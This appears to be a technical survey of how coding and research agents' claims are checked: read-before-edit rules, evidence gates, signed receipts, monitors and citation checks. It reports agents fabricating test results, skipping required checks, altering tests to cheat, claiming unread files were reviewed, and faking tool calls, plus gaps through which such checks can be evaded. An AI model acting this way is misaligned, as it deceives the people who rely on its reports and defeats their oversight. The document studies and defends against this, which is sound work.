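When a file has changed since the agent read it, Claude Code now applies the agent's edit and adds a note to the result saying that the file contains other changes. The agent is then supposed to re-read the file before making edits that depend on the surrounding code. This advice replaces a rule under which Claude Code refused the first edit.

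Agents often miss changes that someone else makes to the code during a task. In *SWE-Touch*, Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave nine frontier models software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. While the agent was working, a simulated user edited the code that it was about to modify. The share of problems solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and in nearly two-thirds of the failures the agent never noticed the edit.

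The experiment measures the harm from missing a change, but not how much of that harm Claude Code's old rule would have prevented. Exact matching would catch a user's edit if it altered the quoted passage. But if the user had changed a function a few lines away, the old rule would have forced a read, while the new one would allow the edit and add the note. A useful test would run the same problems under both rules and compare the share solved and the number of calls.

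Claude Code can also alert the agent to a change before it edits anything. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, version 2.1.124 added a reminder for cases where a user or a program edits a file but the conversation has no room left to show the differences. The reminder tells the agent that the file changed and that it should re-read it if it needs the current content, but the agent can still ignore this.

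### What counts as a read

For older models, and for newer ones when the strict rule applies, the definition of a read determines when the agent may edit a file. Anthropic has widened that definition twice. In the notes for versions 2.1.86 to 2.1.91, it announced that the agent could edit a file after viewing it with the shell commands `cat` or `sed -n`, which print all or part of a file. In June 2026, it added searches within a single file.

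The current list also includes `head` and `tail`, which print the beginning or the end of a file. The command must name one file and must not pass its output to another command, which could discard all of it before the agent sees it.

A search with `grep` normally prints only the lines that contain the search term. An agent that searches a 2,000-line file for "timeout" and gets one line back has still met the requirement for the whole file. In the example above, an agent that found the line this way would not have seen the comment above it, and even the strict rule would have allowed the mistaken edit. Meeting the rule shows only that the agent has had some contact with the file, not that it has seen or understood the relevant code.

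The rule treats partial views inconsistently, since one matching line from a search satisfies it and a truncated first page of several hundred lines does not. A possible justification is that an agent running a search chose to see only part of the file, while one that asked for the whole file and got a page of it might not realise that the rest is missing. But the distinction then protects the agent only from misjudging how much it has read.

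A stricter gate could require that the agent has seen the lines it is changing and, for example, the 20 lines on either side. The Read tool returns line numbers, so code could check this from the trace. This gate would have caught the timeout mistake. It would also block many harmless edits, such as correcting a spelling error in a comment, and it would miss problems in other files, which often contain code that depends on the edited function.

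### Retry loops after a refused edit

A refusal is useful only if the agent then does something different. If the quoted passage is out of date and the agent resubmits the same edit, the tool will refuse it again because the passage still isn't in the file. The agent can repeat this until it runs out of time or money, much like Reddy and colleagues' airline agent, which kept getting the same rejection. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude rereads the file before editing in these cases, but the documentation gives no figures for how often Claude fails to do so.

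The July change removed one cause of such loops. Previously, if a formatter or a user changed another part of the file, an agent's edit failed every time until the agent re-read the file. The edit now succeeds on the first attempt if the quoted passage is intact. Loops can still occur when the quoted passage itself has changed.

Another feature may have made it harder for agents to recover after misquoting a file. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.86* lists a change that saved tokens by stopping the Read tool from repeating the content of an unchanged file. An agent that reread a file to correct a misquote received only a short message that the file was unchanged, and had to find the text earlier in the conversation. Anthropic removed this message on 3 November 2026, according to its changelog, so a second read now returns the full text.

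Claude Code could also end a loop by including the file's current text in the refusal, since the agent has already named the file. A limit on identical attempts, like the one in American Express's design, would help if the loop continued anyway.

### Stella Laurenzo's logs

The best-known data on how Claude Code reads before it edits come from an issue that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026. She argued that the product had been unusable for complex engineering since February. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her analysis covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The agent's reads per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0. By the end of the period, about one edit in three was to a file the agent had not read in its recent tool history.

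The word "recent" probably explains how the last figure could be so high when Claude Code at that time refused every edit to a file that the agent had not read in the conversation. If an agent read a file at the start of a long session and edited it 50 calls later, it satisfied the rule, but a count that looked back over only the last few calls would treat the file as unread. Refused attempts may also have added to the total, since a log can record the agent's request whether or not the tool carried it out. Files that the agent had just created may have added to it too, because the agent knows their contents without reading them. The figure therefore shows how recently the agent had read its files, and is not evidence that a third of edits bypassed the rule.

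The fall from 6.6 to 2.0 is also hard to interpret. An agent that makes 660 reads and 100 edits has a ratio of 6.6. If it still makes 660 reads but splits its work into 330 smaller edits, the ratio drops to 2.0. The ratio would also fall if the team moved from exploring unfamiliar code to making routine changes in code the agent had already read. Counting the different files read per task would be more informative.

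Even so, the decline shows the limits of the rule. It requires only one read per file per conversation, so an agent that used to open related files, tests and documentation can stop doing so without triggering a refusal. If Laurenzo's interpretation is right, her team lost this additional reading, which the rule never required.

It is unclear how many people's work the logs represent. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives identical totals, and benvanik wrote that Claude had produced the report from "my extensive data", so much of the evidence may come from one developer. He adds that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held the bulk of his work, leaving only a summary analysis. Nobody can therefore recount the reads and edits from January, the month when he says the product worked as he expected.

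A model also wrote the complaint. *Issue* (rileymichael, 2026), from a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, quotes its line "This report was produced by me — Claude Opus 4.6". How this affects the numbers depends on what the model did. If Claude wrote a script that counted Read and Edit calls, anyone with the logs could rerun it to check the result. Other measures require more judgement, because someone has to decide which cases belong in each category. For example, TechRadar reports that cases where Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

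Another user's analysis, the *Claude Code EAP Report* by shcv, separates the two kinds of work more clearly. Shcv used a model to classify tasks and draft the text, and ordinary code to compute most of the numbers from 518 sessions. This makes the arithmetic easier to trust, but the report contains 529 statistical comparisons. If nothing had changed and the author made no correction, about 26 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

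Anthropic disputed part of Laurenzo's explanation. She had connected the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that the update hid the reasoning from users without reducing it. He pointed out that the stored transcripts would lack the hidden text, which had probably influenced the analysis. He acknowledged two other changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned, including the launch of Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model decides how much to reason. His point about hidden text is a good objection to her measurements of reasoning, but it does not affect the counts of reads and edits, because tool calls stay in the transcript.

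In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic later traced the complaints to three product changes and stated that it had resolved all of them by 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's own tests had missed the problems, partly because its staff used different versions of the software and partly because the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% loss of quality from changes to the prompt. Users' logs can therefore reveal a decline that a developer overlooks, but they are much less useful for identifying its cause, since the model, the prompts, the software and the team's tasks may all change in the same month.

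The logs also predate the relaxation of the rule, and Opus 4.6, the model that signed the complaint, must still read a file before editing it. The logs therefore cannot show whether newer models read enough without the rule. Anthropic could find out by recording whether the agent had seen the surrounding lines before each edit and whether somebody later reversed the change. If edits to unread files are reversed no more often than comparable edits to files the agent had read, the old rule mostly added unnecessary reads for these models.

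## Software tests reported as passed but never run

A coding agent helping to build Nidus, a system for governing AI-written software, marked features "passed" without ever testing them. In *Nidus*, Gorinevski (2026) describes the incident and the gate he built in response. Nidus keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured file, and a program checks every proposed change to that file against rules before saving it. Agents from three model families (Claude, Gemini and Codex) wrote about 100,000 lines of code this way, including Nidus itself.

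The false entry named "governance-audit" as its witness, meaning the source cited to confirm the result. Agents had to supply evidence of testing, and at first they could write it themselves. A gate that accepts an agent's own statement can check only its form. Writing "passed" is quicker than running the tests, which may fail, and it satisfies the gate even if the feature doesn't work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model asked to fill in a test record can easily produce what such records usually contain. Agent-C's confirmation tool, which let the agent report the customer's approval, had the same weakness.

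### Taking the record out of the agent's hands

The first of the remedy's three parts is a list of approved sources of evidence, such as the test program, the build pipeline and human review. Nidus rejects evidence attributed to any other source. The list alone would achieve little, because the agent could falsely name "ci-pipeline" as the source.

The second part is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The server computes it from the test files, so the agent never handles it. The rule that Nidus applies to each entry is roughly

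$$\text{evidence accepted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{witness registered} \,\wedge\, \text{hash present}$$

Neither condition requires that a test ran. The third part ensures this with a single tool that runs the tests, computes the hash and writes the record in one operation. The agent can call the tool but can't submit a result without it. Gorinevski assumes that the test program and the server can be trusted. He does not explain how Nidus confirms that an entry citing human review came from a human.

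The hash also covers only the test files, so it still matches if the agent changes the code after passing the tests. Gorinevski mentions that a further rule can rerun the tests at delivery, which would close this gap. *Relic* (2026) describes a gate that requires a new check whenever the code has changed since the last one. In 25 programming runs, the gate refused the agent 40 times, 26 because checks were out of date and 14 because a build or check had failed or was unavailable. The agent averaged 70.9% on the benchmark's own tests, compared with 64.2% for a standard agent. The whole protocol differed between the two agents, so the refusals may account for only part of the gain. The system recorded 933 check results, of which 515 were inconclusive.

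### A chain of gates for chip design

Another agent, which was designing circuits for FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure), skipped checks instead of inventing their results. The last step, synthesis, turns a design into a configuration for the chip and runs on rented cloud machines. The written procedure required cheaper checks first, including a simulation, but the agent repeatedly went straight to synthesis, wasting $100–150 per failed run. It later wrote, "I optimize for speed over correctness." As with the PocketOS agent's reply, this may not be the real cause.

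Gorinevski turned the procedure into a chain of gates, each with a required witness and a list of earlier gates it depends on. In his example, gate FI-1 is the pre-synthesis check, and its witness is a simulation program. FI-1 depends on FI-0, FI-0b and FI-0c. FI-0c is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit has certain properties.

Suppose the agent has genuine records of a successful simulation and of the first two gates, and tries to deliver the feature. The checker goes through the chain, finds no evidence for FI-0c and blocks the delivery with a message that FI-1 requires FI-0c to pass first. The agent must run the formal verification before it can deliver. This is an ordering rule like those in Agent-C, except that each step needs evidence from an approved witness.

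As Gorinevski describes it, the gate blocks the delivery of a feature, but the money is spent when synthesis starts. An agent that can start synthesis from a shell could therefore waste $100–150 before it learns that a check is missing. To prevent this, the gate would have to control the command or the credentials that start the run.

### What the Nidus paper measures

Gorinevski lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence as the reason for the new rule. He gives no total number of entries, so the rate is unknown, and no count for the period after the rule took effect. A count of zero would prove little, because the gate rejects the entries that the count would include. The paper does not report more useful results, such as whether features delivered under the gate had fewer faults or whether the failed synthesis runs stopped, and it has no comparison project without the gate. All the deployments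 belong to one organisation, and Gorinevski has applied for a patent on part of the design. The account is good evidence that agents fabricate test records when they can, but weak evidence of how much the remedy helps.

The paper does test whether Nidus protects its own file. Gorinevski tried to delete 49 elements from a sandbox project one at a time, and Nidus blocked 32 of the deletions. It allowed all ten attempts to delete a rule, because the sandbox lacked a setting that makes rules permanent. With the setting on, it blocked the one deletion he tried. Rule deletions matter because an agent that can delete the evidence rule does not need to fabricate evidence.

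Checking a change against 238 rules took about half a second, and saving it took 2 to 5 seconds in total. These times don't appear to include running the tests, which is probably the slower step and the one the agent skipped.

### How often agents claim checks that never happened

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored the same runs with and without the trace. The agents answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. One method looked for words from a reference text in the answer and marked 63.4% of 306 Gemini-2.0-Flash runs as correct. A second method checked the tool calls, their arguments and the reported values against the trace and the tools' true outputs, and marked only 5.6% as correct. In 51% of the runs, the model reported results that no tool had returned or actions that no tool had completed.

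People who don't see the tools' actual outputs can make the same mistake. Three annotators marked 100 answers using only the reference texts and accepted eight in which the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

Gurram found that the share of runs reporting a tool result when no tool had run ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The models are old, and the program running them caused much of the problem. Among the nine proprietary models, 469 runs had no executed tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the program accepted the answer without running the tool. A program that stopped the model after each request and ran the tool would have prevented most of these cases.

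Newer models still claim work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if the agent received even one line unique to that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in its final report, and in another 213 it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

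Only 366 reviews were complete. Even if agents claimed completeness for all of them, the false claims would outnumber the true ones, so a user without the trace would be right more often by disbelieving the claim. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in easier work.

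Current coding agents seem to invent entire test runs less often. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the author could check. But the task asked for new tests, which made running them an obvious step. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files with almost no explanation. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the other agents never did.

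In everyday use, agents often run no checks. *Soei* (2026) examined 322 to-do items that agents marked as completed after editing code. For 57.8% of them, the agent ran no check between the edit and the completion mark. When agents did check, they mostly ran the changed program, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of their checks. A user could easily take a completion mark to mean that the item was tested, though it isn't an explicit claim of testing.

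Comparing answers with the trace while the agent works is harder than scoring runs afterwards. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per run. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the agent gave 144 correct answers without the monitor and 41 with it, though some of the drop was variation between runs. The monitor withheld 186 answers. The agent had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly without the monitor, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. The number rule performed badly partly because it wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

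### Comparing a command's stated purpose with its effects

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method in which the agent states the purpose of each command and a program compares that statement with what the command did. To run a shell command, the agent must choose one of seven types of purpose and give a reason of at least 20 characters. Three of the types are for commands that the agent promises will change nothing: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setup, making lasting changes, undoing a change and cleaning up.

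The surrounding program rejects any command that lacks a proper declaration. It runs the others and compares the project's files before and after. It then writes the declaration and the observed changes to a journal outside the folder the agent can access. In one example, the agent declares that it is testing a hypothesis, but its command disables a line in a test file. The checker records a contradiction because commands of the declared type are not supposed to change files.

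The checker detects false statements about changes to files, so it could miss the Nidus problem of tests reported as passed but never run. A command that only printed "all tests passed" would change no files, so it would be consistent with an agent's declaration that it was verifying finished work. The journal would still contain the command, and a reviewer could see that no test had run.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the system on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They gave 206 tasks to each of two open-weight models. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished. The agent cheated in 49 of those, altering the tests in 16 and writing code tailored to the faulty tests in 33.

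| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 |
| Cheating disclosed in the agent's stated reasons | 14 | 30 |
| Declaration contradicted by the recorded effects | 1 | 2 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, or 90%. The automatic comparison found a contradiction in only three runs, and the agent's reasons had already disclosed the cheating in all three. Two people identified the disclosures by reading the reasons, one of which described a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". A model that learned to give vaguer reasons would be much harder to catch.

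The checker found so little partly because the agents edited most code with file tools. The program assigns a type to those tools itself, so the agent makes no declaration that its actions could contradict. EPISTEME also has a simpler feature that might catch more, which flags every change to a protected file, whatever the agent declares. With the test files protected, it should catch all 16 runs in which the agent altered the tests, though it would also flag honest repairs to a faulty test.

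Bobadilla and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, or how many contradictions or warnings the checker raised in the 351 runs without cheating. The two readers assessed only runs already known to involve cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily a reviewer would find the 49 cheating runs among all 400. They also don't report the system's overhead. It examines the project's files before and after every call, and the median run had 8 calls for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. This is probably quick for small exercises but could be slow for a large project.

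The experiment also had no comparison group of agents working without declarations, so it is unclear whether having to give reasons made the agents cheat less, disclose more or complete fewer tasks. The system only observed the agents and did not stop any cheating. It has a stricter mode that refuses a command declared as read-only if its text contains an editing operation, but the experiment did not test that mode.

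### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code computed from a record with a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the record and nobody has altered it since. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) apply this to code written by agents. They work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. In their design, a program stores the log of each agent session and signs a statement that links the logs, identified by their hashes, to the resulting code change. A gate later checks the signature and the hashes and blocks the release if anything is missing. The agent has no access to the stored logs or to the key, which it could otherwise use to put a valid signature on a false test result.

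A correctly signed statement can still be incomplete or false. It can omit a session whose log never reached the collecting program, and it can include false entries that were already in the log before signing. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

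How a gate treats missing results matters as much as the signature. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub, where many developers store and review code, treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A change can therefore pass the gate when a required test never ran, even if no one fabricated a result. They recommend that a check report failure when it has no evidence. They have not published results from using their design.

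Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested a related scheme that signs a receipt for every tool call. The agent has to cite a receipt for each claim about a tool's result, and a program compares the two. The printed formula for the signature is

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id} \mid \text{tool} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time})$$

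where HMAC is a standard method of computing such a code with a secret key $K$. The formula leaves out the number of results and the facts extracted from the output, which are the fields that the program compares with the agent's claims. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change those fields without invalidating the signature, although anyone with the original output could detect the change. A signature protects only the fields it covers.

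Basu reports that the scheme caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91% of all false claims, wrongly flagged 4% of honest answers, and added 12 milliseconds of delay. The test had six types of false claim with 200 examples each, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87% rather than 91%. Basu inserted the false claims into prepared answers, and a working agent's errors may be harder to match with a receipt.

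### Tests that ran but proved too little

Even a complete and truthful record may contain a test that doesn't support the agent's claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and agents. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, and only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken or when.

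The second set comes from cases in which a user challenged the agent and it admitted the error. Users are more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a test that never ran, so these figures may undercount invented tests. Overstated results are still a large part of the problem, and a gate like the one in Nidus would not stop most of them.

In one case, an agent tried to repair a plugin that had been hanging when the program started. The plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should now start normally. The user tried it, and it hung again. The test had run, but it had used a stand-in for the program the plugin was supposed to work with. Checking for an approved witness and a correct hash would have confirmed that the test passed without revealing the stand-in. A developer could require a test with the real program, but somebody has to think of that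 requirement in advance.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were among these. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Some of the detector's false alarms occurred because it was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, which that command normally does. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

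## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

Research agents search the web and write reports with citations. Each citation implies that the source exists, that the agent consulted it, and that it supports the sentence beside it. Any of these can be false, and each requires a different check.

| Fault | Check that catches it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Existence check | A request to the address |
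| The source exists, but the agent never opened it | Access check | The trace |
| The agent opened the source, but it does not support the claim | Support check | The claim, the passage, and usually a person or model to compare them |

An access check also catches most invented addresses, because an agent can't have opened a page that never existed. A reader who has the report but not the trace can still use an existence check, which also detects pages that have disappeared since the agent read them.

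Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance in an agent's run. The evidence on the three faults therefore comes from separate studies.

### Invented and dead addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Eight systems were language models with web search, and two were deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. An address failed if it returned an error or could not be reached. A failed address counted as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy.

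| | Addresses | Failed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 web addresses per question, and about 15 of those in a typical report were invented. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41, of which one or two were invented.

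Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent web addresses more often than models with web search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the deep-research addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented them less often than the average for the eight models. The result is about one product, since superseded, and doesn't show that longer research generally leads to more invented addresses.

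The archive test can also mislabel a real address as invented if the page vanished before the archive copied it. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as failures, but gaps in the archive raise the estimate.

Failure rates also vary by subject. On a second, larger set of expert-written questions, 4.0% of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave failed in mathematics and 17.4% failed in healthcare.

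### Results before and after an existence check

Rao and colleagues then gave three models with web search a tool that labels a web address as live, dead, probably invented or impossible to classify. The models could replace bad addresses before answering. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of addresses classified as dead or invented fell sharply.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
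| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true share of remaining bad addresses is probably higher, because the tool could not classify 10–20% of the addresses the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for these answers, it would add about 1 percentage point for Gemini and 2 for the other two models, so roughly 1–3% of the addresses would still be bad.

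GPT-5.1's improvement is also hard to measure. Its starting rate of 16.0% is almost twice its 8.5% rate on the full set of questions, where the researchers classified addresses differently. It gave 46 addresses per question on the full set but proposed only 11 with the tool. The two runs are not matched, but a model can reduce its bad citations partly by citing less. Rao and colleagues do not report whether the answers became less complete or how much time the tool added. Claude averaged four rounds of correction per question, and GPT-5.1 averaged two and a half.

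The experiment did not include the deep-research agents, and each model decided what to do with the tool's results, so the check was not a gate. The small model gpt-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of addresses were still bad, and 48 invented ones remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A gate would have blocked those 48 whatever the model did. But if a gate only deletes the address, the claim stays in the report without a source, so the agent should have to find another source or drop the claim.

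Rao and colleagues suggest letting agents cite only pages they have visited. Code can perform this access check by comparing the cited addresses with the successful page reads in the trace. Search results the agent never opened would not count. They speculate that OpenAI's agent may already have such a restriction, which would explain its lower rate of invented references, but they could not inspect the product and did not test the idea.

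### Binding a claim to its source and its run

An access check becomes less reliable when the answer, the citations and the trace are stored separately. All three may be genuine, yet a citation can end up attached to the wrong sentence, or an answer to the trace of a different run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this with a receipt for each claim that binds four things together:

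1. The claim, with its exact position in the answer.
2. The supporting passage, with the document's identifier, the passage's start and end, and the exact quote.
3. The execution, meaning the ordered list of everything the agent did up to and including the answer.
4. The state of the source, meaning which version the agent saw and whether it had permission to see it.

The program computes a hash of each part and then one for the whole:

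$$\text{receipt hash} = H(\text{execution} \,\|\, \text{claim} \,\|\, \text{position} \,\|\, \text{passages} \,\|\, \text{source state})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the parts. To check a receipt, a program cuts the stated characters out of the answer and compares them with the claim. It does the same with the passage in the saved version of the document, then recomputes the hashes. If someone moves a receipt to another claim or another run, at least one comparison should fail.

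Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,280 altered receipts, 128 for each of ten kinds of alteration. Some had a different claim or passage, and others came from another run or cited another version of the document. The check caught 1,275 of them and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. A simpler system, which stored citations and a trace under a shared run number, caught 95% of swaps between runs but only 23% of citations moved to a different claim. The receipt check caught 99% of both. The precise position of the claim accounts for most of the difference.

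Hu and colleagues also replayed the records in two ways. One reloads the saved files and repeats the checks without running the agent, which takes 1.3 milliseconds. The other runs the agent again and compares its steps with the originals, which takes about 17 seconds. In four sets of 7,650 runs, between 10 and 18 runs per set failed one of the two replays. The agent worked from fixed copies of the documents. Rerunning it would be much less reliable on the live web, where search results and pages change.

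Receipts add little overhead, taking less than a millisecond to create and check and increasing the storage needed for records by 17%. However, like the signed logs described earlier, a receipt can preserve a false entry. Outsiders can replay only one two-event case from the supplementary material, which is not enough to confirm the figure of 1,275.

### An invented claim that passes the first two checks

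In a hypothetical report on home heating, an agent invents a finding about energy bills. It writes, "The Northfield trial found that heat pumps cut household energy bills by 40%," and cites a page that says, "The Northfield trial found that heat pumps cut household gas use by 40%. It did not measure energy bills."

The existence check passes because the page is live. The access check passes because the trace shows the agent opened the page and received the passage. A receipt for the claim would also be valid, since the sentence is in the answer, the quote is on the page and the run is genuine. Wang and colleagues would record only a "candidate" link here, meaning that text from the page may have contributed to the claim, but nobody has established that the text supports it.

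Whether the invented claim passes the support check depends on the rule the check uses. The simplest rule that Hu and colleagues tested accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the cited passage. Every word of the invented claim appears there, so it passes.

Their stricter rule, the "conflict-aware guard", also requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and it rejects the claim if the two contain opposite words from a list of 23 pairs. Fifteen of the pairs are colours, such as red and blue. The others include "before" and "after", but none is about gas use and bills. Since 40 and Northfield both appear in the passage, the rule as published would accept this claim too.

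A language model that compares the two texts should detect that the trial did not measure bills and would probably reject the claim, but such models also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues compared several methods on 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages. The counts below follow from their published rates, which imply that the passage supported the claim in half the pairs.

| Method | Unsupported claims accepted (of 192) | Supported claims rejected (of 192) |
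|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 180 | 2 |
| Half the words match | 62 | 22 |
| Conflict-aware guard | 14 | 28 |
| Language-model judge | 23 | 22 |

A valid receipt is almost no evidence that a claim is supported, since 94% of the unsupported claims had one. The guard let through fewer unsupported claims than the language model and took 0.2 milliseconds instead of 0.7 seconds, but it rejected more correct claims. Some of its success may be due to the kinds of error in the test. It accepted 18 unsupported claims instead of 14 when tested on wording and kinds of error that its developers had not used to design it.

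Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used receipts with a working agent. Receipts alone left task success at 71.4% and the share of unsupported claims accepted at 28.8%. With the guard and a rule that stopped the search once the agent found support, task success was 72.8% and that share fell to 6.2%. Removing unsupported claims requires a support check, though receipts help an auditor reconstruct what happened.

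### Correct claims whose evidence is spread over several passages

Strict support checks can also reject correct claims. Suppose the heating report says that gas use fell by 40% in the first winter and 35% in the second. One passage on the trial's website gives the first figure and another gives the second, and the agent cites both. The guard accepts a claim only if a single cited passage passes every test:

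$$\text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{facts}(\text{claim}) \subseteq \text{facts}(s)\ \text{ for some cited passage } s$$

Here "facts" means the numbers, names and dates. The guard never combines passages, even if they are next to each other. The claim contains both 40 and 35, but each passage contains only one of them, so the guard rejects a correct, fully cited sentence. It would also reject a statement that the reduction shrank by 5 percentage points, because neither passage contains the number 5.

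How often this happens is unknown. Hu and colleagues report "coverage" of 46% for the guard and 60% for the word-matching rule. On the 384 pairs, these figures equal the share of all pairs that each rule accepted, rightly or wrongly, so the guard's lower coverage does not show that it lost many correct claims. It accepted 54 fewer pairs than the word-matching rule, of which 48 were unsupported and 6 were supported.

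The 28 supported claims the guard rejected don't measure how often it rejects claims that need two passages, either. Annotators labelled a pair unsupported if the cited passage alone did not settle the question, so the test probably counted rejections of two-passage claims as correct.

The agent can often avoid the problem by writing two sentences, each with its own citation, but comparisons and totals need both figures at once. The check could treat all the cited passages as one text, but it might then accept a false claim. For example, a report on two companies could give the first company's name with the second company's profit, and both would appear in the combined text. It is better to verify each component against its own passage and then judge whether the components together establish the claim.

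### Fetching the evidence again

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in Sauron, a system that grades an agent's finished work against a list of requirements. One model, the investigator, searches the trace and the final files and proposes small factual claims. Each claim must have a locator, a precise reference such as an event number or a file path.

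1. It rejects the claim if the locator is missing or unsuitable for that type of claim, or if it cannot retrieve the source.
2. It fetches the cited material itself and does not rely on the investigator's copy.
3. Code checks exact facts, such as whether a tool call took place, which of two events came first, or what value a field contains.
4. For anything that needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited material and decides whether the material fully supports the claim.

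Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason, and it can revise them. It can then propose a verdict on the requirement, but the verdict must be based on one or more verified claims.

For example, if the investigator claims that the agent emailed a report but cites a source the system cannot retrieve, the system rejects the claim at the first step. If the investigator claims that an account look-up returned $200 but the recorded result is $250, the system rejects the claim when it compares it with the fetched record. The invented heating claim would reach the fourth step, because its locator works and code cannot determine what the passage means.

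The code checks are also weak on free text because they accept an expected value if it appears anywhere in the stored value. So "shipped" would match a return status of "not shipped", the status that should have blocked the refund in Barke and Murali's example.

### Accuracy and cost

Sanayei and colleagues ran Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks, such as reviewing a user's subscriptions, with 2,586 requirements that people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron agreed with the people on 97.5% of the requirements and cost $298, or about $3 per task. Gandalf, the best of the four existing systems they tested, agreed on 95.3% and cost $388. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron agreed on 94.9%, making twice as many errors as with Sol (131 instead of 65), but cost $7.80 in total, about a fortieth as much.

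In a second test, the researchers altered records of finished runs to simulate failures, including claims of actions the agent had never taken. Sauron detected 97% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 2% of the unaltered records.

They also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Removing the model that judges support lowered the main accuracy score (F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms) from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut the cost by a third. Sending the exact facts to that model instead of checking them with code made almost no difference to accuracy or cost, partly because the test contained few such facts.

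These results do not show how well Sauron would check citations in research reports or perform as a gate. It graded the work after the agent had finished, and took about 1.7 minutes per task when grading them one at a time. That delay might be acceptable before a long report goes to its reader, but not before each step of a live conversation.

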